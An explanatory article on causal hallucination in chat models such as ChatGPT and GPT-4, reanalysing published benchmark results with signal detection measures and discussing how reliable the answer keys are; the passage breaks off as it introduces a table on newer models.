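# Causal hallucination in ChatGPT and other chat models, and whether prompting can fix it

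## What is causal hallucination?

Causal hallucination is the tendency of chat models such as ChatGPT to assert that one thing caused another whether or not anything supports the link. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2023) applied the term to ChatGPT after testing four OpenAI models that it grouped under that name. One error in the paper involves a news sentence about a man who walked into his old office at an accounting firm with a shotgun the week after it fired him, shot three people, and fled with the police behind him. Asked whether there was a causal relationship between "walked" and "fleeing", ChatGPT answered "Yes", while the answer key has "No". ChatGPT explained that people typically flee from an intimidating situation, which it identified as walking into the office with a shotgun, even though the man who walked in was the one who fled.

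Gao and colleagues define causal hallucination as a tendency to assume causal relationships "regardless of whether those relationships actually exist". A single invented cause is little evidence of this tendency. Any system that answers thousands of hard questions will get some wrong, and a model that missed real causes as often as it invented false ones would be inaccurate but not biased. Detecting the tendency takes many questions, some about causal pairs, which the answer key marks as causally linked, and some about non-causal pairs, which it marks as not linked. Researchers call the task of telling the two apart event causality identification when the events come from a text.

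Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, turned the definition into a number, the Causal Hallucination Rate (CHR):

CHR = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

A model that always answers "Yes" gets every causal pair right and every non-causal pair wrong, so it scores 100 percentage points. A model that always answers "No" scores −100. A score of zero means only that the model isn't biased toward either answer. A model that guesses at random scores about zero, and so does one that gets every pair right.

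The term's usage varies. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) describes causal hallucination as mistaking semantic association (two things that belong together in meaning) for causation. That description can apply to a single answer as well as a tendency, and it includes an explanation of the error. Gao and colleagues' definition leaves the explanation open, which is an advantage while the explanation is in dispute. Taken literally, their "regardless" is too strong. It would mean that the truth has no influence on the model's answer, but a positive CHR requires much less than that.

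### Three questions about a cause

Whether a causal answer is wrong depends on what the user asked. Take a woman who keeps a diary of her coffee and her sleep. One entry reads: "Three coffees after dinner. Awake until two." She could put any of these questions to a chat model:

- Does the text state or imply that the coffee kept her awake?
- Do the data in the diary show that coffee shortens her sleep?
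- Is it true that coffee shortens her sleep?

The question about the text concerns the causal relations that a passage expresses or implies, which Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, call "semantic causality". The diary entry implies a cause without using a word such as "because", and annotators differ on whether that is enough. Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell (2015), in *Annotating Causal Language Using Corpus Lexicography of Constructions*, marked a link only where the writer used an explicit causal expression. They left out sentences like "After I drank some water, I felt much better", because "after" may refer only to time. Caselli and Vossen (2017), in *The Event StoryLine Corpus*, the collection of news reports that supplied the Detroit sentence, also accepted links that a reader has to infer. Whether a "Yes" counts as correct can therefore depend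 on which annotation rule is used.

For the question about the data, suppose the diary covers thirty days and shows that the woman sleeps less on nights after she drinks a lot of coffee. The model has to judge what this record can support. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) uses the term "causal caution" for an answer that admits the evidence is too weak to establish a cause, explains why, and proposes a further check. Here, the check could be an experiment in which the woman tosses a coin each evening to choose between ordinary and decaffeinated coffee.

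The question about the world can be general or particular. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with smoking, which raises the risk of lung cancer in general but may or may not have caused one patient's cancer. Similarly, caffeine keeps people awake, but it may or may not have kept this woman awake last Tuesday, when the neighbours were also having a party.

An answer can be right for one question and wrong for another. If the diary contains the sentence "I slept badly because I walked under a ladder", "Yes" is correct about the text but not about the world, since walking under a ladder doesn't cause bad sleep. Coffee does disturb sleep, but the thirty-day record alone does not establish this, so a model that tells the woman her data prove it has answered her question wrongly, even though the claim about coffee is true. A reading test alone therefore cannot show how a model handles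 data, and anyone who reports a rate of causal hallucination should specify which question the model had to answer.

### Correlation and cause

Two things are correlated when they vary together, as coffee and short nights do in the diary. Several arrangements of causes can produce the same correlation. Researchers draw these arrangements as causal graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. The arrangements differ in what would happen if the woman gave up her evening coffee.

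| Behind the correlation | In the diary | If she gives up evening coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Caffeine keeps her awake | She sleeps longer |
| Indirect cause | Coffee keeps her working past midnight, and the late bedtime shortens the night | She sleeps longer, unless she works late anyway |
| Reversed direction | Bad nights come in runs, and after each one she drinks more coffee | Her sleep stays the same |
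| Common cause | A deadline makes her drink more coffee and also keeps her awake with worry | Her sleep stays the same |

Statisticians call the distortion from a common cause "confounding". A short record may also contain a chance correlation. And if she writes in the diary only after bad nights, she has no good nights to compare them with.

The distinction between direct and indirect causes is less firm than the table suggests, because it depends on which variables the graph includes. Adding "hour of falling asleep" to the diary replaces the direct arrow from coffee to short nights with two arrows that pass through the new variable. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which tests models on whether one variable directly causes another, treats indirect links and reversed links as separate kinds of error. It also acknowledges that some arrows may be missing from its answer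 key because of choices made in building the graphs. Calling an indirect cause direct is less serious than reporting a cause where there is only a common cause, because the first error mislabels a real causal connection, while the second leads the user to change something that will have no effect.

The Detroit sentence contains such a chain. Walking in allowed the man to shoot, and he fled because he had shot people. In everyday speech, one could call the walking an indirect cause of the flight. Caselli and Vossen include enabling conditions among their links, but they do not infer a link between the two ends of a chain from the links in between. In their own example, an earthquake brings down buildings and leaves people trapped. They link "earthquake" to "trapped" because the earthquake answers the question of why people were trapped, not because the collapse connects the two. By the same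 test, the natural answer to why the man fled is that he had just shot three people, which supports the "No" in the key.

ChatGPT's "Yes" is arguably loose rather than false. The annotators chose which pairs of events to link, so a pair without a link may be one they rejected or one they never considered. ChatGPT's reasons are harder to defend, because nothing in the sentence suggests that the man found his own arrival frightening.

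### How a chat model learns, and what a prompt changes

A chat model writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, its guesses are close to random. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, over a vast amount of text until the model ranks likely continuations highest. At this stage the model is trained only to predict the next word a writer used, so a false claim about causes that many people have written trains it in the same way as a true one.

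A model with only this training continues a text and does not reliably answer a question. Developers therefore train it further, and for the first version of ChatGPT the best-known part of that was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the procedure that OpenAI used on an earlier model, GPT-3:

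1. Hired contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learned to predict their rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the chat model's weights so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

The procedure rewards truth to the extent that the people ranking the answers recognise and prefer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one component of what developers now call post-training, alongside instruction tuning (the imitation in step 1) and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

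A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives to the finished model. It affects what the model writes next but doesn't change the weights. In the Detroit case, the simplest prompt is the news sentence and the question. In-context learning means putting solved examples before that question. One of Gao and colleagues' examples, from a report on an earthquake, gives the answer "No" for "struck" and "quake", on the grounds that a verb and its subject make up one event and cannot cause each other.

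Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) obtained it by including the intermediate steps in the solved examples, so that the model produced similar steps for the new question. ChatGPT's explanation of why the gunman fled came from a prompt of this kind. A user can also ask the model to think step by step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls chain of thought a standard prompting approach, but models are now also trained to use it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. If such a model avoids a causal error by reasoning at length, the prompt may have had no effect.

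Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and it changes the model's weights. A developer could fine-tune a model on thousands of news sentences with the causal links marked. The model would then answer the plain Detroit question differently, with no example in the prompt. RLHF also changes the weights. Asking whether prompting can fix causal hallucination means asking whether the right text can fix it without changing the weights.

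### The two claims

Gao and colleagues claimed that ChatGPT asserts causes too readily. This is true of a model only if it does worse on non-causal pairs than on causal ones, on a test that contains both. A model that always answered "No" would get full marks on a test of non-causal pairs alone. Zhao and colleagues use the term "causal neglect" for the opposite failing, in which a model declines to infer a cause although the passage gives enough evidence for it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) scores the endorsement of invalid causal claims separately from the rejection of valid ones.

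Gao and colleagues also believed that "relying solely on prompts cannot fundamentally solve" the problem, though they allowed that better prompts than theirs might exist. Their claim depends on what counts as a fundamental solution. A model has a threshold, the amount of apparent support it needs before it says yes. A prompt that tells it to answer "Yes" only when certain may raise that threshold, in which case the model will assert fewer false causes but miss more real ones. Its discrimination, meaning how well it tells causal from non-causal pairs regardless of how readily it says yes, may not improve at all. Gao and colleagues compare such a trade to robbing Peter to pay Paul, and they count the problem as solved only if accuracy rises on both kinds of pair.

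Even with that standard fixed, the claim about prompts can mean either that the prompts people had tried by 2023 fell short or that no prompt could ever succeed. Experiments can settle the first claim. Supporting the second requires a general argument about what prompts can do, and a single prompt that reliably met the standard would refute it.

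## How was it measured in ChatGPT, and what was found?

The evidence that ChatGPT asserts causes too readily comes from tests that Gao and colleagues ran in March and April 2023 on four OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The two davinci models are predecessors of ChatGPT, since OpenAI made gpt-3.5-turbo by training text-davinci-003 further on conversations. The main tests were "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt included no solved examples. It held only the question and, for some datasets, the sentence it was about. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among likely tokens, to 0, so chance had little influence on the answers. GPT-4 answered a sample of 1,000 items from each dataset.

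### What the models had to answer

Three of the datasets consist of texts in which annotators had marked causal links between events:

- EventStoryLine contains 258 news reports on 22 topics, mostly disasters, crimes and trials. Gao and colleagues used 20 of the topics and asked only about events in the same sentence. The corpus has 1,770 causal pairs of that kind, and *Identifying while Learning for Document Event Causality Identification* (2024) counts another 3,855 that span two sentences.
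- Causal-TimeBank contains 184 news documents and only 318 causal pairs.
- MAVEN-ERE contains 4,480 Wikipedia articles and 57,992 causal pairs. Its makers had not released the answers to the test set, so Gao and colleagues used the development set.

Each question named two words from a sentence and asked the model whether there was a causal relationship between them. For example, one sentence describes a woman who returned to a food factory with a gun minutes after her employer suspended her, killed two women and injured a third co-worker. The answer key has "Yes" for "suspended" and "injuring".

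The other two datasets, COPA and e-CARE, come without a passage, so they test what a model knows about the world. COPA has 1,000 questions about everyday life. e-CARE has 21,324 questions on a wider range of topics, including specialist fields such as biology. Each question gives an event and two options, and asks which option is its cause or its effect. For example, did a man fall unconscious because an assailant struck him in the head, or because the assailant took his wallet? Gao and colleagues asked these questions in their original form. They also split each one into two yes-or-no questions, one for each option, so half of the event-option pairs were causal.

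They also used e-CARE to test whether the model could explain why a given cause leads to a given effect. Human judges accepted 85% of GPT-4's explanations and 89.5% of those written by people. Every pair in this test was causal, so it could not show whether the model invents causes. It does show that a model can explain real causes well and still judge poorly whether a cause exists.

### Accuracy on each kind of pair

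The table gives the percentage of causal pairs, then of non-causal pairs, that each model got right when it had to answer yes or no.

| Model | EventStoryLine | Causal-TimeBank | MAVEN-ERE | COPA | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 80.0 / 43.1 | 75.2 / 41.9 | 92.9 / 21.2 | 55.6 / 92.4 | 18.5 / 95.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 74.4 / 67.7 | 64.4 / 71.9 | 75.1 / 53.6 | 80.4 / 82.3 | 41.0 / 86.4 |
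| gpt-3.5-turbo | 80.2 / 54.4 | 82.6 / 55.0 | 85.8 / 28.5 | 96.3 / 43.2 | 75.5 / 66.9 |
| GPT-4 | 94.7 / 41.4 | 97.4 / 39.1 | 92.4 / 33.9 | 97.9 / 38.5 | 84.8 / 57.5 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 59.5 / 83.6 | 46.4 / 87.8 | 75.7 / 86.9 | – | – |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 63.8 / 82.8 | 62.3 / 86.4 | 76.6 / 87.1 | – | – |

GPT-4 recognised nearly all the causal pairs in the news datasets but also labelled most of the non-causal pairs as causal. Both GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo did worse on non-causal pairs than on causal ones in all five datasets. Their predecessors did not show this consistent pattern. On e-CARE, text-davinci-002 answered "No" for more than four out of five causal pairs, and text-davinci-003 leaned towards "No" on three of the five datasets. Causal hallucination therefore describes the two chat models much better than the whole group that Gao and colleagues call ChatGPT.

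The last two rows are for BERT and RoBERTa, much smaller language models that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on each dataset's own training examples. These models err in the opposite direction, correctly rejecting most non-causal pairs but missing many causal ones. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, most of which are non-causal. The table omits the paper's figures for these two models on COPA and e-CARE because they can't all be right. For example, BERT's reported overall accuracy on e-CARE is 65.0%, which is lower than both its accuracy on causal pairs (65.7%) and its accuracy on non-causal pairs (95.2%).

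The OpenAI models' tendency to answer "Yes" also varied within a dataset. On EventStoryLine they answered "No" more often as the number of words between the two events grew, and most of them also did so as the number of events in the sentence grew. They were better at recognising causes signalled by an expression such as "lead to" than causes a reader has to infer.

### Why GPT-4's precision was 6%

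On Causal-TimeBank only 6.1% of GPT-4's causal verdicts were right. This looks far worse than its results on either kind of pair, and the reason is the base rate, the share of all pairs that are causal. Zhao and Yan count 298 causal pairs among 7,656 in this dataset, or 3.9%, and *A Survey of Event Causality Identification* (2024) gives 318 among 7,608, or 4.2%. Gao and colleagues' percentages fit a sample of 39 causal and 961 non-causal pairs:

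- GPT-4 said "Yes" to 38 of the 39 causal pairs (97.4%).
- It also said "Yes" to 585 of the 961 non-causal pairs. This is its false-positive rate, 60.9%.
- Its precision was therefore 38 / (38 + 585) = 6.1%.

A model that always answered "Yes" would have had a precision of 3.9%. If half the pairs had been causal, GPT-4's precision would have been 62% with the same recall and false-positive rate. On EventStoryLine, where about 19% of the sampled pairs were causal, its precision was 27.2%, although its false-positive rate (58.6%) was almost the same as on Causal-TimeBank. Other models that answer "Yes" too often get similarly low precision on Causal-TimeBank. *SERE* (2026) reports 5.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.7% for Gemini-1.5-pro.

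Precision matters to someone who wants to extract every causal link from a set of news reports, because most pairs of events in them are unrelated. To reach a precision of even 50% while finding those 38 causes, GPT-4 could have made at most 38 false positives, a rate of 4%. But precision changes with the base rate even if the model's behaviour stays the same, so it is a poor way to compare that behaviour across datasets.

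Gao and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned small models "comprehensively outperformed" ChatGPT, based mainly on F1. This score combines precision and recall, so it also depends on the base rate. Their precision figures for Causal-TimeBank don't match their accuracies. They report a precision of 41.4% for BERT and 39.9% for RoBERTa, but the accuracies in the table above imply only about 13% and 16%, given that 3.9% of pairs are causal. The precision figures may come from a different run or a different selection of pairs. GPT-4's precision of 6.1% is low either way, but how far it falls below the small models is uncertain.

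### Separating bias from discrimination

Let H be the hit rate, meaning the share of causal pairs that a model calls causal (the same quantity as recall), and F its false-positive rate. Accuracy on non-causal pairs is 1 − F, so the Causal Hallucination Rate can also be written as

CHR = H + F − 1

This form shows that CHR goes up with every extra "Yes", right or wrong. For GPT-4 on EventStoryLine, CHR is 94.7 + 58.6 − 100 = 53.3 percentage points, the value Zhao and Yan report. A coin flip and a perfect judge both score 0, so discrimination needs a separate measure.

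Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on uncertain evidence, provides one. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) say it applies to any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimuli apart. Researchers now apply it to language models too. In *Represented but misread*, for example, Laubrock (2026) uses it to separate a model's ability to recognise AI-written text from its tendency to answer "human".

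The theory assumes that each pair of events gives the model some amount of apparent support for a causal link. Across all the causal pairs these amounts form a bell curve, and across the non-causal pairs they form another, usually centred lower. The model says "Yes" whenever the support exceeds its threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Nobody has to observe the curves to calculate it, because the two rates are enough:

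d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The same two numbers locate the threshold:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A threshold halfway between the curves gives c = 0, and a negative c means the model is biased towards "Yes". *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both formulas to chat models and corrects rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z would be infinite.

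For GPT-4 on EventStoryLine, z(0.947) = 1.62 and z(0.586) = 0.22, which gives d′ = 1.62 − 0.22 = 1.40 and c = −½ (1.62 + 0.22) = −0.92. GPT-4 separated causal from non-causal pairs fairly well, so Gao and colleagues' "regardless" can't be taken literally, but it output "Yes" on weak evidence. With the same discrimination and a threshold halfway between the curves, it would have classified about 76% of each kind correctly. Its CHR would have dropped from 53 to 0, but it would have missed about one causal pair in four instead of one in nineteen.

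Applied to all the accuracies above, the two measures give the following results, with CHR first and d′ second.

| Model | EventStoryLine | Causal-TimeBank | MAVEN-ERE | COPA | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | +36.9; 0.7 | +33.3; 0.5 | +71.7; 0.7 | −36.8; 1.6 | −76.7; 0.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | +6.7; 1.1 | −7.5; 0.9 | +21.5; 0.8 | −1.9; 1.8 | −45.4; 0.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | +25.8; 1.0 | +27.6; 1.1 | +57.3; 0.5 | +53.1; 1.6 | +8.6; 1.1 |
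| GPT-4 | +53.3; 1.4 | +58.3; 1.7 | +58.5; 1.0 | +59.4; 1.7 | +27.3; 1.2 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | −24.1; 1.2 | −41.4; 1.1 | −11.2; 1.8 | – | – |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | −19.0; 1.3 | −24.1; 1.4 | −10.5; 1.9 | – | – |

The two quantities are easiest to tell apart on COPA. From text-davinci-002 to GPT-4, discrimination hardly changed, while CHR went from −37 to +59. The later models could still tell causes from non-causes about as well, but they needed less support before answering "Yes". On the other four datasets, GPT-4 had the best discrimination of the four OpenAI models, and on three of those it also had the highest CHR. CHR alone can mislead. On MAVEN-ERE, gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 have nearly the same CHR, but GPT-4's d′ is twice as high.

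The comparison with the small models also changes. On EventStoryLine, GPT-4 discriminated about as well as the fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, and much of its deficit in F1 came from its low threshold. On MAVEN-ERE, the small models were clearly better. On Causal-TimeBank, the comparison depends on which of the paper's figures are right, because RoBERTa's d′ is 1.4 when calculated from its accuracies and about 2.1 when calculated from its precision and recall. Gao and colleagues' conclusion is better supported for DPJL, a specialised method built on RoBERTa. Its precision of 65.3% and recall of 70.8% on EventStoryLine imply a false-positive rate of about 8% and a d′ of about 1.9.

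These values of d′ are approximate. GPT-4's result on Causal-TimeBank is based on 39 causal pairs, and if it had missed two of them instead of one, its d′ would have been 1.4 instead of 1.7. The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small open models on factual questions and found unequal widths in every condition. If the widths are also unequal for causal judgements, models with very different thresholds, such as GPT-4 and RoBERTa, could change places in the ranking. The contrast on COPA is more reliable, because the lean changed greatly there and the discrimination hardly changed.

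Alongside CHR, Zhao and Yan report a simpler measure, the mean of the accuracies on causal and non-causal pairs. Random guessing scores 50% and perfect judgment 100%, so the mean distinguishes the two, which CHR does not. Their GPT-4 figure of 51.40% is wrong, because it is Gao and colleagues' accuracy over all pairs together, most of which are non-causal. The correct figure, the mean of 94.7 and 41.4, is 68.05%. That is higher than the mean for any other model in their comparison, including the small one they fine-tuned to reduce causal hallucination (66.00%). They also give gpt-3.5-turbo a CHR of 43.43 on EventStoryLine, whereas Gao and colleagues' figures give 25.8, so a single CHR should not be taken as a fixed property of a model.

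### The dispute over multiple-choice tests

Other researchers reached much more favourable conclusions the same year. Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT on Sentence Level Relations*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo in April 2023 and found "strong performance in detecting and reasoning about causal relationships". With a plain prompt, the model scored 94.8% on COPA and 74.8% on e-CARE, compared with 90.6% and 70.7% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, reported 97% accuracy. According to Gao and colleagues, that test consisted of 583 causal pairs, and the model only had to identify the cause in each.

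A test of causal direction has no non-causal pairs, so it doesn't penalize a model that wrongly infers causation when there is none. Direction can still matter. The woman with the diary may already be sure that either coffee shortens her sleep or short sleep makes her drink more coffee, and want to know which. A model that is right 97% of the time would help her if one of those is true, but it would not help her find out that a deadline caused both the short sleep and the extra coffee.

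COPA does contain wrong answers, but Gao and colleagues argue that a model facing two options can judge the easier one and ignore the other, and that earlier tests therefore overestimated ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored 98.1% when it had to choose between two options. When Gao and colleagues asked about the same material as yes-or-no questions, it got 97.9% of the causal pairs right but only 38.5% of the non-causal ones.

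Signal detection theory suggests a different reading, because a model choosing between two options only has to pick the one with more apparent support. Two models with the same discrimination therefore get the same score, even if one has a lower threshold for answering yes. In the standard version of the theory, the expected score is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below d′/√2. For gpt-3.5-turbo on e-CARE, the yes-or-no results predict 79% on multiple choice, and it scored 79.1%. For GPT-4, the prediction is 81% and the score was 84.5%. On these questions, the two formats give fairly similar estimates of discrimination, and multiple choice hides only the bias toward answering yes.

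The fit is worse on COPA, where GPT-4's yes-or-no answers predict a score of 89% but it scored 98.1%. Comparing two explanations of the same event may be easier than judging each alone. Some of the questions may also have been in GPT-4's training data, as COPA has been public since 2011.

So ChatGPT can tell good causes and poor ones apart well, as Chan and colleagues report, and still say "Yes" too often, as Gao and colleagues report. Most people who ask a chat model whether one thing caused another don't offer it a rival cause, so the yes-or-no result is more relevant to them.

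Chan and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo on HeadlineCause, a dataset of news headlines that does not force a choice between two causes. "No relation" is one of the possible answers, and random answers would score 20%. Gao and colleagues describe the work as a multiple-choice test on COPA alone, perhaps because they cite a version with a different title. With a plain prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 71.4% on HeadlineCause, close to RoBERTa's 73.5%. Adding solved examples to the prompt made it worse at recognising unrelated headlines and cut its score to 36.2%. A model that could barely recognise the absence of a cause would be unlikely to score 71.4%, although this overall accuracy does not show how many of the errors were invented causes.

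Splitting the COPA questions also creates doubtful labels. In one original question, about why a man fell unconscious, "the assailant took the man's wallet" is the wrong answer because taking a wallet does not knock someone unconscious. But in the yes-or-no version, Gao and colleagues ask whether there is "a causal relationship" between the two events, without specifying a direction. The man's falling unconscious could well have allowed the assailant to take the wallet, so "Yes" is defensible, yet it counts as a false positive.

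An example from e-CARE has a similar problem. One event is that a teacher wants students to think spontaneously, and the other is that "various elimination processes was adopted to achieve that". ChatGPT answered "Yes", which Gao and colleagues present as a mistake, although "to achieve that" seems to give the teacher's wish as the reason.

### How reliable are the answer keys?

Gao and colleagues asked the models the same question for all three text datasets, but the annotators had used different definitions of a cause, which raises a more general doubt about the results.

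| Dataset | What annotators marked as causal | Causes the text only implies | Indirect causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-TimeBank | Two events joined by an explicit causal expression | Left out | Marked only if the wording joins the two events |
| EventStoryLine | An event that helps explain why another happened | Included | Judged case by case |
| MAVEN-ERE | An event that makes another inevitable, or without which the other would not have happened | Included | Filled in automatically along a chain |

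*Annotating causality in the TempEval-3 corpus* (Mirza, Sprugnoli and colleagues, 2014) describes the annotation scheme behind Causal-TimeBank. Under its guidelines, the sentence "After the quake, buildings collapsed and hundreds were trapped" contains no causal pair, because "after" and "and" do not count as explicit causal expressions. On EventStoryLine, an annotator could link the quake to the collapse and the trapping, and the collapse to the trapping. On MAVEN-ERE, once annotators had linked the quake to the collapse and the collapse to the trapping, the link from the quake to the trapping would follow automatically. A model that answered "Yes" for all three pairs would be wrong each time on Causal-TimeBank and right each time on the other two datasets.

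These tests count pairs that the annotators left unmarked as non-causal, so some of GPT-4's false positives on Causal-TimeBank must be implied causes that the annotation guidelines excluded. There could be many of these. On EventStoryLine, where annotators looked for implied links, Caselli and Vossen found an explicit causal expression in only 117 cases, compared with 2,265 links marked by hand.

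If causes are really as common in Causal-TimeBank as in EventStoryLine, at about 188 pairs in 1,000, the key misses 149 of them. If GPT-4 answered "Yes" to 95% of those 149, about 141 of its 585 false positives were correct. That would leave 444 false positives among 812 pairs, a rate of 55% instead of 61%, so the excluded causes would explain a small part of the problem.

EventStoryLine has the opposite weakness because its definition is loose. Its links include enabling conditions, parts of a larger event, and even events that merely share participants. Annotators chose which pairs to consider but could not link verbs of reporting. Zhao and Yan give the example of a lawyer who "argued" that an actress should be allowed to stay at a clinic until a judge "approves" her placement. The correct answer is "No", but if "argued" counts as a verb of reporting, the rules would have excluded a link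 whatever the annotators thought of the lawyer's influence.

Two experts annotated the corpus. On a sample of four topics, their agreement had a Dice coefficient of 0.638, ranging from about 0.48 for a prison escape to 0.72 for a shooting. This coefficient equals the F1 that one annotator would get if the other's links were the answer key. DPJL's F1 on EventStoryLine is slightly higher, at 67.9%. The two figures do not cover exactly the same pairs, but their closeness suggests that fine-tuning teaches a model the habits of a particular group of annotators as well as something about causes. ChatGPT could not learn those habits from the question alone.

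Disagreement on this scale is still far too small to explain GPT-4's errors. If two annotators each marked 188 of 1,000 pairs as causal and agreed to this extent, they would share about 120 links, and each would have 68 that the other lacked. Scoring one annotator against the other would then give a false-positive rate of about 8%, or 12% at the level of agreement for the prison escape, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4. This calculation does not cover links that both annotators left out because of a shared rule, such as the one about verbs of reporting.

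MAVEN-ERE's answer key defines causation the most broadly. In *MAVEN-ERE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) define a "precondition" as an event without which the later event would not have happened, and preconditions make up 82% of the dataset's causal links. By that definition, ChatGPT would have been right about the Detroit gunman, who would not have fled the office if he had never walked in. Three annotators judged each document, and the majority decided. Their agreement was 69.5% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. They considered only pairs whose order in time could be established, so here too some pairs that no one judged count as non-causal.

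The estimates for Causal-TimeBank and EventStoryLine, together with a comparison across all three datasets, make it unlikely that bad labels account for most of GPT-4's lean towards "Yes". If its false positives were mostly real causes that strict annotators had left unlabelled, the false positive rate should be lowest on MAVEN-ERE, which has the most generous labels. Instead it was highest there, at 66.1%, compared with 60.9% on Causal-TimeBank and 58.6% on EventStoryLine. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because the texts differ as well as the labels.

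The labels matter more when the differences between models are small, and for any single verdict. People disagree about causes partly because causation comes in degrees. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (2026) describes causal relations between real events as "often not fully determinate", and its annotators could choose between no causal relation, a moderate one and a strong one. In *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025), annotators rated how likely an event was, given some articles. They disagreed so much that the researchers discarded the ratings. Agreement improved when each event came with a chain of explanation.

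A yes-or-no answer key needs a cutoff somewhere on that scale, and a model with a lower cutoff will produce false positives on borderline cases. Gao and colleagues examined 100 GPT-4 errors on EventStoryLine, taken from answers with written-out reasoning, and their analysis suggests that most were not borderline. They attributed 83 to specific faults, such as invented conditions or a misread sentence, and classed 17 as "other". However, they assumed the answer key was correct, and the Detroit sentence is one of the mistakes they print.

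## Do newer models still see causes that are not there?

Newer models still see causes that are not there in most tests so far, up to and including GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. How often this happens, and whether a bias towards answering "Yes" explains it, depends on whether the model is judging a passage, two named variables, a set of records or an ambiguous story. Nobody seems to have published a false-positive rate for the current GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 models from a test with both causal and non-causal pairs.

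### The same news sentences, newer models

The closest comparison with Gao and colleagues' results comes from Zhao and Yan, who tested several open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on the news sentences of EventStoryLine. Adding half of the CHR they report to the mean accuracy gives a model's accuracy on causal pairs, and subtracting half gives its accuracy on non-causal pairs. The table shows both accuracies for the newer models and repeats Gao and colleagues' figures for GPT-4.

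| Model | Released | Causal pairs right | Non-causal pairs right | CHR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 94.7% | 41.4% | +53.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 89.3% | 28.7% | +60.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 88.9% | 28.6% | +60.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | September 2024 | 93.8% | 17.4% | +76.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | September 2024 | 94.7% | 11.2% | +83.5 | 0.4 |

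Qwen3-30B-A3B came out two years after GPT-4 but did worse. It answered "Yes" to 71% of the non-causal pairs, against 59% for GPT-4, and its discrimination was only half as good. A later release date clearly doesn't fix the problem by itself. But Qwen3-30B-A3B uses little compute, with about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights active for each token, and it was not among the best models of 2025. Among the open models in the table, the two smallest have by far the highest CHR. Finding out whether the leading models have improved would require testing the best model of each year on the same sentences.

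Results for the Qwen family also conflict. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen models show causal neglect in this same task, often claiming that the passage gives too little information. That is hard to reconcile with a CHR of +60 for one of them, unless the direction of the bias changes with the model version or the wording of the question. The survey also notes that many studies test only GPT models or a handful of others, so a result for one family may not apply to another.

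*Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 open models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, could tell if a text states a causal link. The best, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, scored 49.6%. The answer key counted sentences such as "Scientists believe X causes Y" as non-causal, along with every doubtful case, so it would mark some reasonable "Yes" answers wrong. The scores are weak evidence of whether the models tend to see causes that are not there. Some models scored below 5%, but on a test with a fair number of both kinds of text, a model that always answered "Yes" or always answered "No" would do better. Those very low scores more likely come from answers in an unusable form.

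### Named variables

A user can also ask about causes without supplying any passage. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, from August 2026, is the largest test of this kind. It put about 2.5 million questions to 12 open-weight models released between 2024 and 2026, including Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Each question named two variables and asked whether the first directly causes the second, and most versions also defined both variables. The correct answers came from six published causal graphs in medicine, ecology, public health and industry, ranging in size from 7 variables (AsiaM) to 186 (Munin1).

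The word "directly" makes the test harder than the one on news sentences. A model produces a false positive if it calls an indirect cause direct or reverses cause and effect, even though both errors start from a real causal connection. The table separates these errors from other false positives.
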